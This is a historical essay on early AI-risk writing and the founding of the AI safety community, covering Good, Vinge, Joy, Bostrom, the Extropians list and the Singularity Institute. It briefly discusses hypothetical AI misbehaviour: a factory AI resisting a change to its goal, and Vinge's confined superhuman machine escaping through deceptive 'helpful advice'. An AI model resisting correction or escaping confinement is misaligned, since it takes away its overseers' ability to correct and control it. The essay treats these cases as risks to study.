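# Early Letters and Manifestos on AI Risk and the Formation of the AI Safety Community

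## Background: the texts, the people and the question of influence

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Its best-known branch deals with the possibility that machines more intelligent than people could end human life or permanently ruin its prospects. Around 2000 only a few people treated that possibility as a practical problem, and they did much of their talking on e-mail lists. In 2001 Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at a tiny non-profit called the Singularity Institute, had a book-length draft ready on designing benevolent AI. Its first readers were subscribers to the list of the Extropians, a movement that wanted to overcome human limits through technology. According to the covering message, the draft was being circulated "in the community first".

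By the mid-2020s, institutes, foundations, government bodies and the companies that build AI employed people to address the same worry. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a typical route into this work. An undergraduate reads a book on superintelligence with a student group, follows the web forums, decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job at a firm that builds language models. Ahmed and colleagues call the people on this route an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

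As AI safety grew from mailing lists into paid work, its supporters produced dozens of essays, manifestos and open letters. These texts may have helped create the field, but so may progress in AI itself. Deep neural networks took off in 2012, and anyone who followed the news after that could have started to worry without reading a manifesto. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credit both causes, writing that the attention drawn by the most famous of the books and by advances in deep learning "served as a rallying cry for research talent and funding". Elsewhere they are more cautious about the book on its own, saying that its publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding. Scholars differ on when the field began. Burden et al. start its formal period in 2000, while *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) places the main formalisation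 in the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use.

### Six terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A conventional world war is not an existential risk, because humanity could recover from it. In one scenario that would qualify, someone asks an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Some writers use the term only for extinction; IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* cites the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. This narrower definition excludes a future in which humanity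 survives under permanent tyranny.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify. Companies and the scientific community achieve things no individual could, but they do not qualify either, because they are worse than an individual at some tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

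The statistician I. J. Good described an *intelligence explosion* in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task can design a better machine than they can, and that machine can then do the same. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the endless series fits within two years. The argument depends on this assumption or a similar one. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down and no explosion may occur. Good added the condition that the first such machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

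The *singularity* is the predicted point after which technological change driven by greater-than-human intelligence can no longer be foreseen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave the example of science-fiction writers, who met "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach the singularity. Vinge also listed computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

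*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are reliably benevolent toward humans. The short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) gives an example of how a design can fail. An AI in a car factory has the fixed goal of painting cars green. When the managers decide they want red cars, the AI resists the change because a future self with a new goal would paint fewer cars green. As a solution, the introduction proposes an AI that treats its goals as uncertain and knows that fallible humans supplied them.

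*Value alignment* is the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. In remarks published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell summed up the danger as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Value alignment overlaps with Friendly AI, but the terms are not equivalent. For Burden et al., an aligned system acts on the values of a particular entity, which may be one person or institution. A system could therefore be well aligned with someone whose values are bad, but it would not then be Friendly by definition.

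### Essays, statements and letters

In a manifesto, one author or a small group sets out a worldview and a programme and invites readers to join. The word once meant a ruler's announcement to subjects, and modern authors have kept the tone without having a ruler's power. *The Intertextual Aesthetics of Contemporary Art Manifestos* (Erkel, 2025) describes a form that speaks for a collective "we" and projects authority "often before such authority is fully realized". *Words that Shook the World* (Bag, 2008) distinguishes the manifesto from the utopia, whose author imagines an ideal state and gives no route to it, and from the petition, which asks someone else to act. An essay, unlike a manifesto, need not invite readers to join anything. Both depend on the strength of the argument and the reputation of the writer, though writers can also draw on other people's reputations. *Creating Friendly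 AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), for example, has endorsements from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler before the preface.

A position statement gives the view of a panel, a conference or a professional body. Its authority comes from the experts' knowledge and the procedure by which they reached agreement. Experts who issue one are trying to use the claim to knowledge that helps define an epistemic community. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) cites the standard definition of that term, which is narrower than the one Ahmed and colleagues use: professionals with recognised competence in a domain and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it.

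Open letters are short, and much of their force comes from who signs them. In *Observations and a hypothesis on the Harper's letter* (2020), a commentator on that year's dispute over a letter in *Harper's* magazine wondered how much of an open letter's meaning lies in its words and how much in who else has signed. Graminius (2020), in *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices*, interviewed 13 initiators and co-authors of nine letters on climate change and found that academics drew on their professional habits, including peer review and community-building, when producing them. Producing a letter can thus help create the group it appears to represent. Signatures are weak evidence of what the signatories believe, however. In interviews for *Why They're Worried* (2023), few signatories of that year's call for a six-month pause in AI development said they had signed because they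 agreed with all or even most of the text.

### Chronology, 1965 to 2017

Most of these dates come from the online *Timeline of AI safety*. The 1983 entry comes from Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and the entry for the April 2014 article comes from *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019).

| Date | Text, organisation or grant | Kind |
|---|---|---|
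| 1965 | Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Essay |
| 1983 | Vinge, opinion piece in *Omni* on the singularity | Essay |
| 1993 | Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Essay |
| 1998 | Bostrom, "How Long Before Superintelligence?" | Essay |
| April 2000 | Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired* | Essay |
| July 2000 | Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Organisation |
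| June 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* | Design treatise |
| 2002 | Bostrom, "Existential Risks" | Essay |
| 2003 | Bostrom, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" | Essay |
| 2004 | Richard Posner, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* | Book |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Organisation |
| 2008 | Steve Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives" | Paper |
| 2009 | LessWrong | Web forum |
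| 2010 | DeepMind | Company |
| 2012–13 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Organisation |
| April 2014 | Article by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell | Essay |
| Spring 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Organisation |
| Summer 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Book |
| January 2015 | "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" | Open letter |
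| July 2015 | First AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, with Elon Musk's money | Grants |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Organisation |
| June 2016 | Dario Amodei and colleagues, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Paper |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Organisation |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Position statement |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, $30 million | Grant |

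Some of the dates are ambiguous. Virginia Tech's library record places Good's essay in a 1965 volume, while the *Timeline of AI safety* dates its formal appearance to 1966. The Cambridge centre was founded in 2012 and launched in July 2013.

The first organisation was founded thirty-five years after Good's essay, but the idea was not forgotten in between. The *Timeline of AI safety* also lists Edward Fredkin, in a 1979 book, on the difficulty of matching machines' goals to human ones, and a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop that proposed a "theory and practice of machine ethics". Neither led to an institute, so the availability of the argument does not by itself explain what changed around 2000. From 2014, by contrast, books, letters, organisations and large gifts came within months of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which caused which.

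### Five questions to put to a text

The first is who is speaking and what standing or interest they have. *Creating Friendly AI*, for instance, came from a charity that used the paper's preface to invite tax-deductible donations.

Influence also depends on whom a text reached. The Singularity Institute announced the draft of that treatise to "the academic and futurist communities", but only the futurists were sure to be on the mailing list. If the treatise never reached academics, it cannot have persuaded them.

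Writers on superhuman AI often make several claims together: that it is possible, that it will arrive by some date, that it is dangerous, and that people can do something about it. A writer may accept some of these claims and reject others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted the singularity with great confidence but expected it to go well.

These texts can be compared by how certain they sound. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom offered his ranking of extinction scenarios as a basis for discussion, not as a firm assertion. A bold date may attract attention but damage the writer's credibility later.

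Finally, authors differ in what they want readers to do, from giving money to abandoning a line of research. Signatories of the 2015 letter called work on robust and beneficial AI important and timely, which a computer scientist could accept without changing jobs. Some authors request nothing. Their texts may still have changed how people talk, but attributing a donation to them would require unusually good evidence.

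### What it means for a text to shape a community

The claim that a text "shaped" a community is too vague to test. A text can influence a community in at least four ways: by recruiting people, making it more respectable, prompting funding and setting its vocabulary. Each effect needs its own counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the text.

Recruitment looks the easiest kind of influence to document. In 2009 the Singularity Institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first found the organisation there. But people who read long posts about rationality and AI for pleasure were already unusual, and they might have reached the same work another way, or a few years later, without LessWrong.

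The effect on the respectability of AI risk is harder to trace because several events happened close together. The 2015 letter came out in the same month as a conference in Puerto Rico, which Nate Soares of MIRI later called the "turning point" for the attention of leading academics. The letter, the conference and deep learning results could each have contributed to any change in academic opinion that year.

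Dates can sometimes rule out an explanation for a donation. Musk signed the letter and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, but he had already called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014, so the letter cannot have created his concern. It may have provided a place to send the money, which is a real but smaller effect.

Shared vocabulary is the clearest evidence of influence, but it is easy to read too much into it. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002 and three years later founded an institute partly to study such risks, so the institute reflects Bostrom's own influence as much as the paper's. The Cambridge centre is better evidence, since other people founded it and put the phrase in its name. Posner's 2004 book is a useful comparison because, according to a MIRI blog post, its discussion of dangerous AI was apparently independent of Bostrom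 and Yudkowsky, though consistent with their basic points. Somebody would therefore probably have made the argument anyway, but it does not follow that anybody would have built a field around it or used the same words.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The texts show what authors argued and when, but not who was convinced. Mailing list archives record arguments as they happened, before anyone knew how events would turn out, though they over-represent people who liked to post. Founders and donors can name the book that changed their minds, but they are relying on memory, often years later, and may credit a book over a conversation with a friend because it makes a better story.

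Grant records show amounts, dates and recipients, along with the reasons a funder chose to publish. When Open Philanthropy, the large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, it cited an "outstanding" machine-learning researcher's very positive review of one of MIRI's papers. The review helps explain the grant, but not why the funder had come to care about AI risk. Court records can include private messages from the time that their writers never meant for the public, though litigants choose which ones to submit.

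Interviews and polls record what people say when asked, and the answers depend heavily on who takes part. Everyone interviewed for *Why They're Worried*, for example, had signed the letter. Academic studies can describe habits that insiders no longer notice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising Ahmed and colleagues, identifies close-knit networks and shared jargon as sources of the community's influence. But how a community holds together today is weak evidence of what first drew it together. Growth figures can date the field's expansion and show whether it followed a text, a gift or an advance in AI, but they cannot separate the three when all occurred in the same year.

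## Essays by scientists and futurists, 1965 to 2003

### Control of the first machine

Good opened his 1965 essay with a plea for speed: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Later writers often treat *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as an early warning, but Good gave most of its pages to how the brain stores memory and meaning and how an artificial neural network might do the same. The argument that made the essay famous fills one paragraph. In steps, it runs:

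1. An ultraintelligent machine, which by definition surpasses people at every intellectual activity, can design better machines than they can.
2. Repeated redesign leads to an intelligence explosion.
3. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step is hard to dispute because it follows largely from the definition. The second needs an assumption about speed, which Good did not supply. He expected ultraintelligence to come soon after ordinary machine intelligence because he thought that if engineers could build a machine with the intellect of an average person, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no evidence for the factor of two.

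The proviso in the third step implies that Good did not know how to control such a machine and expected to learn from the machine itself. But its advice on control would be useful only if it were already honest and cooperative, so people would need a docile machine before they could trust its instructions. Good did not explain what would make it docile.

Good had proposed other answers before 1965. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is closer to what researchers now call value alignment than anything in the 1965 essay. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built a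 machine first, he supposed that the two machines would hold a summit by satellite and decide to merge. He developed none of these ideas at length.

Good also put a monetary value on an ultraintelligent machine. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and multiplied it by a million to get a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures the investment breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Nearly forty years before Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", Good was weighing a small chance against an enormous prize to justify building the machine. He also noted that "the sign is uncertain" before moving on to discuss hardware. If the machine might be worth minus a megakeynes, the same calculation gives an equally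 strong reason not to build it.

By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat quotes a biographical note that Good wrote that year on receiving a computing award. Good suspected that the word "survival" in his essay's opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Good's assistant knew it existed, so it probably did not persuade the people who were quoting the essay in the 1990s.

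### Prevention and confinement

Competition was already central to Vinge's case in 1993. He quoted Good's paragraph, including its proviso, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

All of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence except the biological one depended largely on better hardware. He got his dates of 2005 to 2030 mainly by extending the trend in computer power, but he acknowledged uncertainty about how computers compared with the brain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally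 believed, in which case the machines might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge wrote that if this second group was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

Vinge was much less tentative about whether the singularity could be prevented. If it can happen, he argued, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. Each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Vinge's short 1983 piece did not make this claim about human society. They also think the claim is dangerous to believe, because people who think the technology is bound to arrive and transform the world have a reason to race for it.

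Vinge then turned to Eric Drexler's suggestion that superhuman machines be confined by physical barriers or built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Over years of such thinking, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. This exposes the weakness in Good's proviso, because the advice on how to control the machine would come from the machine itself. Vinge also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that rivals would build the unrestricted version.

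Vinge's house analogy assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, but Vinge gave no argument that a machine would want to. Later writers had to supply that argument, and Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives was one attempt.

Vinge thought the Singularity was unstoppable, so he looked for ways to influence how it began. He favoured intelligence amplification, or using machines to make people cleverer, and listed projects that a computer science department could start at once, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He had hoped to show that this path was safer, but admitted he had failed. An early reader had warned him that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite, and he conceded that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one descended from fighting animals.

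Vinge first presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity*, appeared that winter in *Whole Earth Review*. Burden et al. quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or even beyond it, and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. About a decade later, Rees nevertheless joined the field that believers in the singularity had started, helping to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

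### Speed and predictability

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the Extropians email list to examine Vinge's claims one at a time. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as processors get faster. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that growth had hardly changed over the last century even though computers had become vastly faster. Hanson estimated that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the current rate, the economy would double about every two years. That would be astonishing by past standards, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, in which everything might change within a month or a day.

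Hal Finney, another subscriber, replied that computers might have been too small a share of the world's thinking to affect growth so far. Hanson accepted that computers could make a difference but wanted to know why it should be so large. Finney doubted a different part of Vinge's case, the claim that nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do. He observed that a butterfly doesn't understand people, yet predicts them well enough to keep out of their way.

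Hanson also criticized Yudkowsky's version of the explosion, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the rate of improvement depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, he argued, hardware should have improved three times as fast after the human population tripled. If it depended on the number of hardware researchers, hiring twice as many next year should halve the doubling time, and he did not think anyone expected that. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback, and that nanotechnology and better-quality thinking would make the real change sharper, which Hanson had no past data to check.

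Vinge's own reply disappointed Hanson. Vinge reduced his position to the claims that technology could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence before long and that people would find the progress that followed harder to understand than past progress. Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In his reply, Vinge also ranked the outcomes by likelihood, with a very abrupt takeoff in distributed computer systems first, followed by no singularity at all because programmers never learn to manage complexity. The 1993 essay had allowed for that failure but had not indicated that Vinge considered it so likely.

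### Progress or relinquishment

The list that hosted this argument belonged to the Extropian movement, whose creed contained no warning about AI. More (1998) set out seven values in *The Extropian Principles*, including perpetual progress, self-transformation and "practical optimism". AI appears once, between electronic communications and neuroscience in a list of technologies that More said would transform life for the better. He favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies but considered timidity unworthy of Extropians. The 1995 version was harsher about pessimists and condemned environmentalists for irresponsible predictions of doom.

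Of the texts in this group, this one best fits the definition of a manifesto. More speaks as "we" throughout and invites readers to share a way of life. He encourages criticism and says that the principles are not absolute truths, which may help explain why an argument like Hanson's could appear on the list. He thanks a "Nicholas Bostrom", among others, for comments on the drafts.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, drew the opposite lesson to More's from much of the same reading. More's list of ten recommended books includes *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology. Joy had read it in the 1980s and felt calm about the future afterward. When he reread it in 1999, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. More saw promise in the book and Joy eventually saw a warning, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that a text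 caused its readers' beliefs.

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. He traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quotes a passage on how people might drift into dependence on machines until switching them off would amount to suicide. The book doesn't reveal until the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy also withheld Kaczynski's name at first when he showed the passage to friends and later when he quoted it in *Wired*.

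Joy's argument differs from Good's. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together, because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and protected information, but individuals or small groups with the right knowledge might be able to use the new technologies. He estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot and, soon afterwards, a robot species. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would take too long to build and would be as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research.

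Joy answered the problem of competition by pointing out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally, and that treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. This precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, as Vinge would have expected of a rival. Joy did admit that the new technologies would be harder to control in another respect. Companies were developing them for profit, so inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale and intrude on trade secrets and privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

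In an early reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on the Extropy site in May 2000, More called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about these dangers for years. Joy had anticipated the second charge, writing that experts kept telling him the worries were old, "as if awareness of what could happen is response enough".

Kurzweil accepted narrow prohibitions, for example on machines that can replicate in the wild, but thought that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave it to less responsible people. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, in a response published the same year, objected that Joy had projected the technology forward without accounting for society. Public protest had recently slowed genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable a year earlier. Their point makes Joy's forecast less certain, but it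 also suggests that people can hold back a profitable technology when enough of them object.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom took a position between More's and Joy's. He thought a complete ban on a technology with large commercial value was probably impossible, but that people could affect the order in which technologies arrived. He proposed slowing down the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, which he called "differential technological development." He gave two reasons why the world was likely to neglect such work. Humanity cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster with no survivors, and everyone benefits from greater safety whether or not they contribute to it, so each country and each generation has an incentive to leave the work to others. Bostrom personally thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of an existential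 disaster below 25 per cent.

A reader could agree with all of this and still think that cancer research or famine relief had a better claim on a donation. "Astronomical Waste", which Bostrom published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, supplied the missing comparison. He began with the cost of delay. The local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A civilisation with advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computing operations per second from each, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could live at one time is therefore

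10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, which gives Bostrom's figure of roughly 10²⁹ lives lost per second. For readers who doubted that simulated people were possible, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10²³ people at a time and about a hundred trillion lives lost each second.

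The argument so far seems to favour haste, which More would have welcomed, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. If the future could last one billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding ten million years of delay. Bostrom therefore told utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, that their principle reduced in practice to "Minimize existential risk!"

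Bostrom did not apply this argument to donations in that paper, but doing so is simple. On his cautious biological estimate of 10²³ lives per century, a billion years, or ten million centuries, would contain 10³⁰ lives. A gift that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰, far too little to measure, would in expectation save ten billion lives, more than the Earth's population in 2003. Vinge had told readers that they could not stop the change, and Joy had asked engineers to give up their work. Bostrom's figures gave people who were not engineers a reason to act, even if they could shift the odds only slightly.

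The same reasoning can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom published a dialogue about it two years later. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But however small a probability the victim names, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it, so someone who strictly maximises expected value would hand over the wallet. Most people take this as a sign that something is wrong with the method, though philosophers disagree about what.

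This problem is worse for the imagined gift than for Bostrom's own example, because one percentage point is not a tiny probability. Nobody can tell an effect of plus one part in 10²⁰ from an effect of minus one part, so Good's uncertainty about the sign applies here too. A grant that accidentally speeds up AI research, or brings a reckless builder into the field, would have an expected harm as large as the hoped-for benefit. The argument can show that reducing the risk would be valuable, but a donor still needs ordinary evidence that a particular project reduces it. The argument is also open to an ethical objection, since someone who thinks that failing to create happy people harms nobody will not count the 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom replied that people already alive also have a great deal to lose in an extinction, which is true, but counting only them gives a far smaller number.

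### Shared devices and requests to readers

The table puts the five questions from the previous section to each text.

| Text | Speaker | Readers | Claims | Certainty | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965 | Statistician and wartime codebreaker | Computer scientists | AI likely by 2000; vital to survival; safe only if docile | Sure of the explosion, less sure of the date | Build it early |
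| Vinge, 1993 | Computer scientist and novelist | NASA symposium; *Whole Earth Review* | Superhuman minds by 2030; possible extinction; no way to stop it | High, with stated ways to fail | Research on human–computer teams |
| More, 1998 | President of the Extropy Institute | Transhumanists | Technology will improve life | Confident, but open to revision | Improve yourself; defend an open society |
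| Joy, 2000 | Chief scientist at Sun | *Wired* readers | Robots by 2030 could replace humanity | Tentative on dates, firm on the remedy | Give up dangerous research |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Philosopher | Transhumanists and futurists | Many existential risks, AI among them | A personal estimate of at least 25% | Study the risks; favour protective technology |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Philosopher | Academic ethicists | Safety outweighs speed | Conditional on utilitarianism | Put risk reduction first |

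Precise dates recur in these essays, and the early ones were wrong. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten (reproduced in Open Philanthropy, 2016). By 1965 he had moved his guess to the end of the century. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years, and said he gave a range of years so that nobody could accuse him of always placing the event a fixed distance ahead. A date turns a philosophical possibility into something readers may live to see. Joy's date of 2030 had that effect on Joy himself, who realised that he might be building the tools for his own replacement.

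Good's phrase about the last invention also lasted. Vinge repeated it, Bostrom used a version of it in his 2003 article on the ethics of advanced AI, and Barrat called his book *Our Final Invention*. The phrase suits both optimists and pessimists, since people might stop inventing either because they no longer need to or because they have died out.

Vinge and Joy both stressed their own reluctance. Vinge wrote that he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Joy insisted that he was no Luddite, described at length his love of computers, and said that he might one day be morally obliged to stop working on software. Readers tend to believe people who argue against their own interest, and a chief scientist who questions computing gains more credibility this way than a philosopher does. But Joy had not stopped, and he ended by describing his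 continuing work on making software reliable. Bostrom made little use of this kind of appeal and relied on definitions and calculations.

Each writer wanted something from readers, but few of the requests suited an ordinary reader. Good needed a funder with £100 million, Vinge needed a computer science department, and Joy needed a profession willing to police itself. Joy did start on his own programme. In an October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, he proposed that it take up the subject alongside its work on arms control. More printed the postal address of the Extropy Institute, but that organisation existed to promote progress. In 2003, Bostrom gave the readers he convinced the strongest reason to donate but named no recipient, although the Singularity Institute was by then three years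 old and already asking for donations.

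## Mailing list archives and the founding of the Singularity Institute

### Speed first, 1996 to 1999

The Singularity Institute grew out of web pages by a teenager who wanted superhuman AI soon and saw no need to make it safe. On 18 November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced two new pages to the Extropians list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, recommending them to "all humans on the planet Earth". "Staring into the Singularity" gave the "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It opened with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs do the research? Robin Hanson attacked this argument on the same list in 1998. Papworth (2005) repeated the question in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

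Yudkowsky soon had doubts about the page, but not about the motto. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 message, he admitted that large parts of the essay were wrong. He had been sure that superhuman minds would be ethical and so would let him live and make him one of them. He still expected them to be ethical, but now thought they might take people apart for spare atoms anyway, perhaps just for efficiency.

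This did not change his plans. He argued that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years, and that some generation would eventually have to choose between the singularity and extinction. If people died creating something greater, he thought, their deaths would at least have a meaning. His commitment was therefore about the same whether he put the chance of the darkest outcomes at 0 or 90 per cent. The argument works only if nobody can affect which kind of superintelligence arrives. If the builders can make the darkest outcomes less likely, the probability matters a great deal, and they should be careful rather than hurry. Yudkowsky did not consider that possibility in the message.

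In April 1999 he started a separate mailing list for people who wanted to act. He announced it to the Extropians in *LIST: Singularitarians*, with a charter that described the members as interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". He wrote that the Extropians often complained that their own list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He would therefore approve each subscriber himself. Applicants needed time, brains, influence or money, but he expected a surplus of brains, so he would relax the standards for any millionaire who was vaguely interested. He wanted tycoons and enthusiasts to learn from each other, and he said the list was meant "to create a community".

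The charter also forbade certain subjects, including "Philosophy, ethics, and morality" (except for brief objections to a specific proposal) and whether a future was desirable in principle. Subscribers who wanted to discuss whether superintelligence would be good for people had to return to the Extropians list.

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the launch to 11 March 1999, which is probably a month too early. The mistake seems to come from the charter, where Yudkowsky wrote "Sunday, March 11th". But 11 March was a Thursday. He dated the charter 4 April and asked people not to post before 11 April, which was a Sunday.

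By late summer Yudkowsky was thinking about an organisation. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the Extropians who had founded their own institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, how large the first groups were, where the early funders came from, how the founders found volunteers and when they incorporated. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he wrote, "but please don't take this as a promise". The Extropians provided a model as well as an audience, since Max More and Tom Bell had formed the Extropy Institute in 1990 (Vita-More, 2006). According to Timelines, a document called "Creating the Singularity" was first mentioned on the Singularitarian list on 17 September.

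### A plan and a creed

Yudkowsky published the document on 1 January 2000 under the title "The Plan to Singularity". The surviving copy is version 1.0.10, which he last modified in April 2001, so he may have changed the wording of individual passages. However, his original announcement to the Extropians, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, included a full table of contents, with sections on blocking patents, the board of directors and whether volunteers were good or bad. The table confirms that he had planned an institute from the start.

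*The Plan to Singularity* argues for hurry by comparing when nanotechnology, AI and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) would arrive. Yudkowsky estimated a date for each, assuming that progress continued at its current pace and neither of the others came first. His even-odds dates were 2010 or earlier for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that could destroy humanity, so he concluded that AI had to arrive first, by 2010 or preferably 2005. He thought money and programmers could bring AI forward by the ten or more years this required, but that nobody could speed up uploading by thirty.

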